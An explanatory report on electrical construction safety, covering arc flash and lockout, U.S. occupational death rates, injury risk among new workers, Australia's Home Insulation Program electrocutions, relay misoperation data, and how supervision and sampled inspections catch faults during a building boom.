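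An arc flash can burn people who haven't touched anything. If a wrench falls across two conductors in a switchgear cabinet, current can jump through the air as an arc hot enough to vaporize copper. An arc at 300 volts and 20,000 amps releases 6 million watts. If the breaker opens in a tenth of a second, the arc releases about as much energy as a third of a pound of TNT. If an engineer has set the protective relay wrong and the breaker takes half a second to open, the arc releases five times as much.

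The best protection against both is to cut the power and prove that it is off. In a procedure called lockout, workers find every source that could feed the equipment and open its switch. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the switch, so nobody can close it until everyone has finished. They also discharge any stored energy. A qualified person then checks a voltage tester on a live source, takes six readings on a three-phase circuit (between each pair of conductors, and from each conductor to ground), and checks the tester again in case it failed during the readings.

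Beginners are more likely to miss a power source, such as a backup generator that also supplies a cabinet. Solar panels produce voltage whenever light falls on them, and batteries stay charged, so parts of a solar farm or battery can stay live even with every switch open.

Some workers know the power is on and go ahead anyway. One, an employee of an electrical and air-conditioning firm, was electrocuted after entering a roof space. The Coroners Court of Queensland found that a safety switch, which cuts the supply when current leaks to ground, would have saved him.

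### How many workers die

The table shows deaths from all causes, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*.

| Occupation | Deaths in 2024 | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 53 | 5.3 |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | 47 | 6.9 |
| Construction supervisors | 105 | 12.8 |
| Lineworkers | 21 | 13.8 |
| Construction laborers | 334 | 15.8 |
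| Construction helpers | 18 | 35.8 |
| All workers | 5,070 | 3.3 |

Lineworkers died at about four times the rate of workers in general. But their rate is based on only 21 deaths, so it could easily change by a third from one year to the next by chance.

Many of these deaths were not caused by electricity. ESFI (2026), an electrical safety foundation, reports that electrical deaths averaged 6.0 per 100,000 lineworkers and 2.9 per 100,000 electricians from 2011 to 2024, roughly half of each group's total death rate in 2024. Falls and vehicles account for many of the non-electrical deaths.

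Electricity killed 130 American workers in 2024, down from 142 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). ESFI found that about 70 percent of workers killed by electricity are not in electrical occupations. The most common cause is contact with an overhead line, which accounts for 43 to 49 percent of the deaths in ESFI's publications, while arc flash accounts for 2 percent. A construction boom could therefore kill crane operators and laborers who were never taught to keep clear of power lines, even if every electrician were well trained.

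### Are new workers more likely to get hurt?

Insurers often report that about a third of injured workers are in their first year on the job. This figure alone doesn't show that new workers are injured at a higher rate, because in an industry with high turnover, a third of all workers might be in their first year.

Breslin and Smith's *Trial by Fire* (2006) is more informative because it compares injuries with the number of people at work. They combined Ontario workers' compensation claims with labor force surveys and adjusted for age, sex, occupation and industry. People in their first month on a job were more than four times as likely to have an injury that kept them off work as people who had been there over a year.

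Some of the gap in injury rates between new and experienced workers may come from the tasks they are given. Suppose that carrying material causes 10 injuries per 1,000 worker-years and terminating cables causes 2, no matter who does the work. If beginners spend 80 percent of their time carrying material, experienced workers spend 20 percent, and both spend the rest terminating cables, their injury rates will be 8.4 and 3.6 per 1,000 worker-years. Beginners would then get hurt more than twice as often without being any less careful, and better lifting equipment would help them more than a longer safety course. Adjusting for occupation doesn't remove this problem, because an apprentice and a journey-level electrician have the same occupation but do different work.

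The death rates have the same problem. Construction helpers die at nearly seven times the rate of electricians, but some of them help roofers, who have one of the highest death rates in construction. Construction supervisors, who are usually very experienced, die at more than twice the rate of electricians.

Apprentice electricians, however, do not appear to be overrepresented in electrical deaths. ESFI lists 45 electrical deaths of electricians' apprentices and 212 of electricians in OSHA's records, so apprentices account for 18 percent of the total. By the earlier estimates, they make up between an eighth and a quarter of the trade. Supervision and simpler tasks may offset their lower skill. Some people recorded as electricians may also have been apprentices, which would raise the apprentices' share of deaths.

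Experienced electricians can also be new to a site. If the first month at any new site were four times as dangerous as later months, an electrician who changed sites once a year would have (4 + 11) ÷ 12 = 1.25 times the risk of one who stayed. One who moved every three months would have twice the risk. A boom that depends on traveling electricians could therefore cause more injuries even if none of them were beginners.

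### Australia's Home Insulation Program

In February 2009 the Australian government announced it would pay for ceiling insulation in millions of homes, partly to create jobs for less skilled workers during the financial crisis. The main phase began on July 1 and ended abruptly on February 19, 2010, after four installers had died. ANAO, the national audit office, found that the industry grew from around 200 firms to 10,834 registered ones and insulated about 1.1 million roofs.

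The growth was so fast partly because the government paid installers directly and newcomers needed no experience, qualifications or insulation training. In April 2009, state officials warned that the program's size would increase the risk of poor work by unskilled installers. From September, supervisors had to prove their competence, but the government didn't extend this requirement to all installers until February 2010, the month the program closed.

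Three of the four installers who died were electrocuted, all in Queensland. Matthew Fuller, 25, collapsed in October 2009 while laying metal-based sheeting, and Rueben Barnes, 16, collapsed in November while laying fiberglass, according to the Queensland Government's *Inquest into the deaths of Matthew James Fuller, Reuben Kelly Barnes* (2016). Mitchell Sweeney, 22, died early in 2010. Installers often fixed foil sheets with metal staples, and a staple driven into a hidden cable could make the whole sheet live. The fourth, Marcus Wilson, died of heat exhaustion.

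The state coroner found that the companies had not adequately trained or supervised any of the three Queensland workers, according to a news report reposted on the blog Cognate Socialist Dystopia (2013). Barnes was a first-year carpentry apprentice who had been with his employer for less than a month.

In 2014, the Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program also found that the program had let "very large numbers of inexperienced workers" do potentially dangerous work, SBS's *Batts bureaucrats could face repercussions* reported. Its head, Ian Hanger, concluded that the four deaths would not have happened if the government had designed and run the program properly. *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* (2014) lists seven failings, including the decision to relax training requirements and the lack of a robust audit system until after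 the first death. According to Architecture & Design, officials had relied on supervision instead of training but never defined what supervision meant.

A government opposed to the program had set up the commission, but ANAO had already found many of the same faults in 2010. An essay that Menadue excerpted in *The Royal Commission into the Home Insulation Program* argued that Hanger had ignored the states' role in enforcing workplace safety. The Fifth Estate's *Has foil insulation been made a scapegoat?* reported that substandard house wiring had contributed to each electrocution. That makes inexperience only part of the cause, but a better-trained installer might have switched off the power before entering the roof.

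ANAO estimated that the program created 6,000 to 10,000 jobs. Four deaths among that many workers in a year would be a rate of 40 to 67 per 100,000, similar to the rate for American roofers. The true rate was probably lower, because more than 10,000 firms took part, so many more people must have done some of the work.

It is less clear that the program made insulation more likely to cause fires. Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures* reported 224 house fires, or about 20 for every 100,000 roofs. But Grog's Gamut (2011), a blog citing Australia's national science agency, gave a rate of 2.4 fires a year per 100,000 insulated homes before the program and 2.5 after it. Austin's *HIP Royal Commission submission (Part 5)* cited the same agency to argue that fires per installation fell during the program. If insulation is most likely to start a fire soon after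 installation, a rush of installations would cause many fires at once even if each was as safe as before. The earlier industry was also a low standard for comparison because, according to Crikey, only South Australia licensed insulation installers before the program.

About 29 percent of the 13,808 roofs inspected by March 2010 had some deficiency, ranging from minor faults to serious dangers. Further inspections and repairs were expected to cost A$424 million, 29 percent of the A$1.45 billion spent on installation.

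Power construction in the United States already has stricter rules, since most states license electricians and large owners inspect their contractors' work. The Australian program is therefore more useful for predicting what could happen if a country dropped those rules to speed up construction than for predicting the effects of a boom with the rules in place.

### What relay failures show about skill

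A protective relay misoperates when it fails to trip, trips too slowly or trips when it shouldn't. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2025) recorded 1,085 misoperations out of 19,370 protection system operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6 percent, down from 6.4 percent in 2020. Misoperations contributed to 34 of the 60 transmission events that NERC analyzed for 2024.

| Cause in 2024 | Share of misoperations | Who probably made the mistake |
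|---|---|---|
| Incorrect settings | 26% | The engineer who chose the settings |
| Errors left after site work | 9% | The technician who wired or tested the relay |
| Design errors | 4% | The design engineer |
| Logic errors | 4% | The engineer who programmed the relay |
| Equipment failure, other and unknown | 57% | Often nobody on site |

Field technicians are most clearly responsible for the 9 percent of misoperations, about 98 a year, caused by errors left after site work. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers a region around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic, gives examples such as test switches left open, wiring errors and settings loaded into the wrong relay. In 2024, one such error stopped a relay from disconnecting a generator during a fault on a 345-kV system, which could have damaged the generator.

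Little evidence so far suggests that an influx of beginners has made relays less reliable. In ReliabilityFirst's region, misoperations fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives a misoperation rate of 4.55 percent for the West in 2024, the lowest in five years, and WECC reported 4.3 percent for the last quarter of 2025. But many of these relays were installed before the current boom, and a wiring mistake can stay hidden until the first fault.

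The misoperation rate can also change for reasons unrelated to skill. It rose from 8 to 12 percent in the Northeast between 2023 and 2024. NERC blamed flooding, repeated failures of the same equipment and a change in one company's reporting, among other causes. Milder conditions also raised the rate by reducing the number of correct relay operations.

### Defects in solar farms and batteries

A solar farm has many thousands of plug-in connectors, and plugs from two manufacturers may click together but make poor contact. The joint can then overheat and start a fire. A beginner who hasn't learned to check the brand has no reason to suspect a problem.

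The most alarming inspection results come from rooftop systems rather than solar farms. Clean Energy Associates, a company that sells quality inspections, reported serious safety problems at nearly all of the roughly 600 rooftop systems it audited. Owners may be more likely to order an audit when they suspect a problem, which would inflate that share. Even careful crews will also leave some faults in a large system. If a system has 3,000 connections and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being bad, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95 percent. The number of faults per thousand connections would be a better measure of a crew's skill.

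In 2024, EPRI and its partners reviewed 81 failures of grid batteries and could identify the root cause of only 26. Among those, problems with integration, assembly and construction were the most common cause. This suggests that skill on site matters, but the category also includes poor decisions about how to combine the parts.

Most of the battery failures with a known age happened during construction or in the first two years of operation. This is weaker evidence of bad installation than it seems, because most batteries are new. If the number of batteries doubles every year, three quarters of them are less than two years old, so about three quarters of failures would involve batteries that young even if age had no effect on the failure rate.

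### How much rework slows a project

Mistakes slow a project because someone has to fix them:

useful work = crew size × (1 − share of hours spent on rework)

If 10 percent of hours go to rework, a crew of 100 delivers the work of 90, and it would take a crew of about 111 to deliver the work of 100. Rework takes more hours if the crew first has to remove the bad work. Suppose 10 percent of the work is faulty, and each hour of faulty work takes an hour to remove and another to redo. The crew then spends 120 hours on what should have taken 100, so a crew of 100 delivers the work of about 83.

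Adding beginners can be worthwhile even if it increases rework. Suppose 100 electricians spend 5 percent of their hours on rework, so they deliver the work of 95. If 100 beginners join them and each does 44 percent as much work as an electrician, the crew can do the work of 144 electricians before rework. Even if rework rises to 15 percent of hours, the crew delivers the work of 122. Rework would have to reach 34 percent before the beginners added nothing, though that limit would be lower if it included the time spent teaching them.

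The delay caused by an electrical fault can depend more on when it is found than on how many hours it takes to fix. An electrician can fix a loose connection in minutes while the cabinet is still open, but the same fault may hold up every other crew if it appears during a data center's integrated test. At Vogtle, cable faults that went unnoticed for months helped delay a reactor.

### Supervision, narrow tasks and inspection

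Supervision works only if someone is close enough to stop a mistake. An experienced electrician who watches a beginner test for voltage can prevent a death, but a supervisor who visits three sites a day mostly sees finished work. Limits on the number of apprentices per electrician are a crude way to ensure close supervision, and relaxing them would be safest where there are no live circuits.

Giving beginners narrow tasks helps them learn quickly, but it doesn't teach them about nearby dangers. The workers who died laying insulation in Queensland also had a narrow task, and they were killed because of wiring that wasn't part of it. Narrow tasks are therefore safest on a new site before the power is turned on, and riskier in a data center where some halls are already live.

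Factory testing catches faults in a module before it ships, but not the mistakes that field crews make when they connect it.

Independent inspectors can find faults that a crew has missed or has reason to hide. They don't need to check everything to identify a careless crew. The chance of finding at least one fault in a random sample is:

chance of finding a fault = 1 − (1 − fault rate)^number checked

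If 2 percent of a crew's connections are bad, an inspector who checks 50 has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, and an inspector who checks 150 has a 95 percent chance. But either inspector would still leave most of the bad connections unchecked. Sampling therefore suits low-voltage work that is easy to repair, but every medium-voltage termination needs to be tested.

Inspections also have to start before the work expands. ANAO found that Australian officials had planned to control the risks with audits, but started them so late that the problems overwhelmed the department. The 13,808 inspections by March 2010 covered little more than 1 percent of the roofs.

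Inspectors may also become scarce, since many are former electricians. Wiring an extra 50 GW of data centers a year would take 225,000 to 350,000 electricians. If each hour of inspection covered 50 hours of electrical work, the work would require 4,500 to 7,000 inspectors. That is few compared with the size of the trade, but inspectors would have to be experienced, and contractors would want the same people as supervisors. Cities usually pay inspectors on fixed salary scales, so they could struggle to keep them if data center contractors offered more. Owners could hire private inspectors instead, but inspectors who depend on an owner for future work may hesitate to delay that owner's project.
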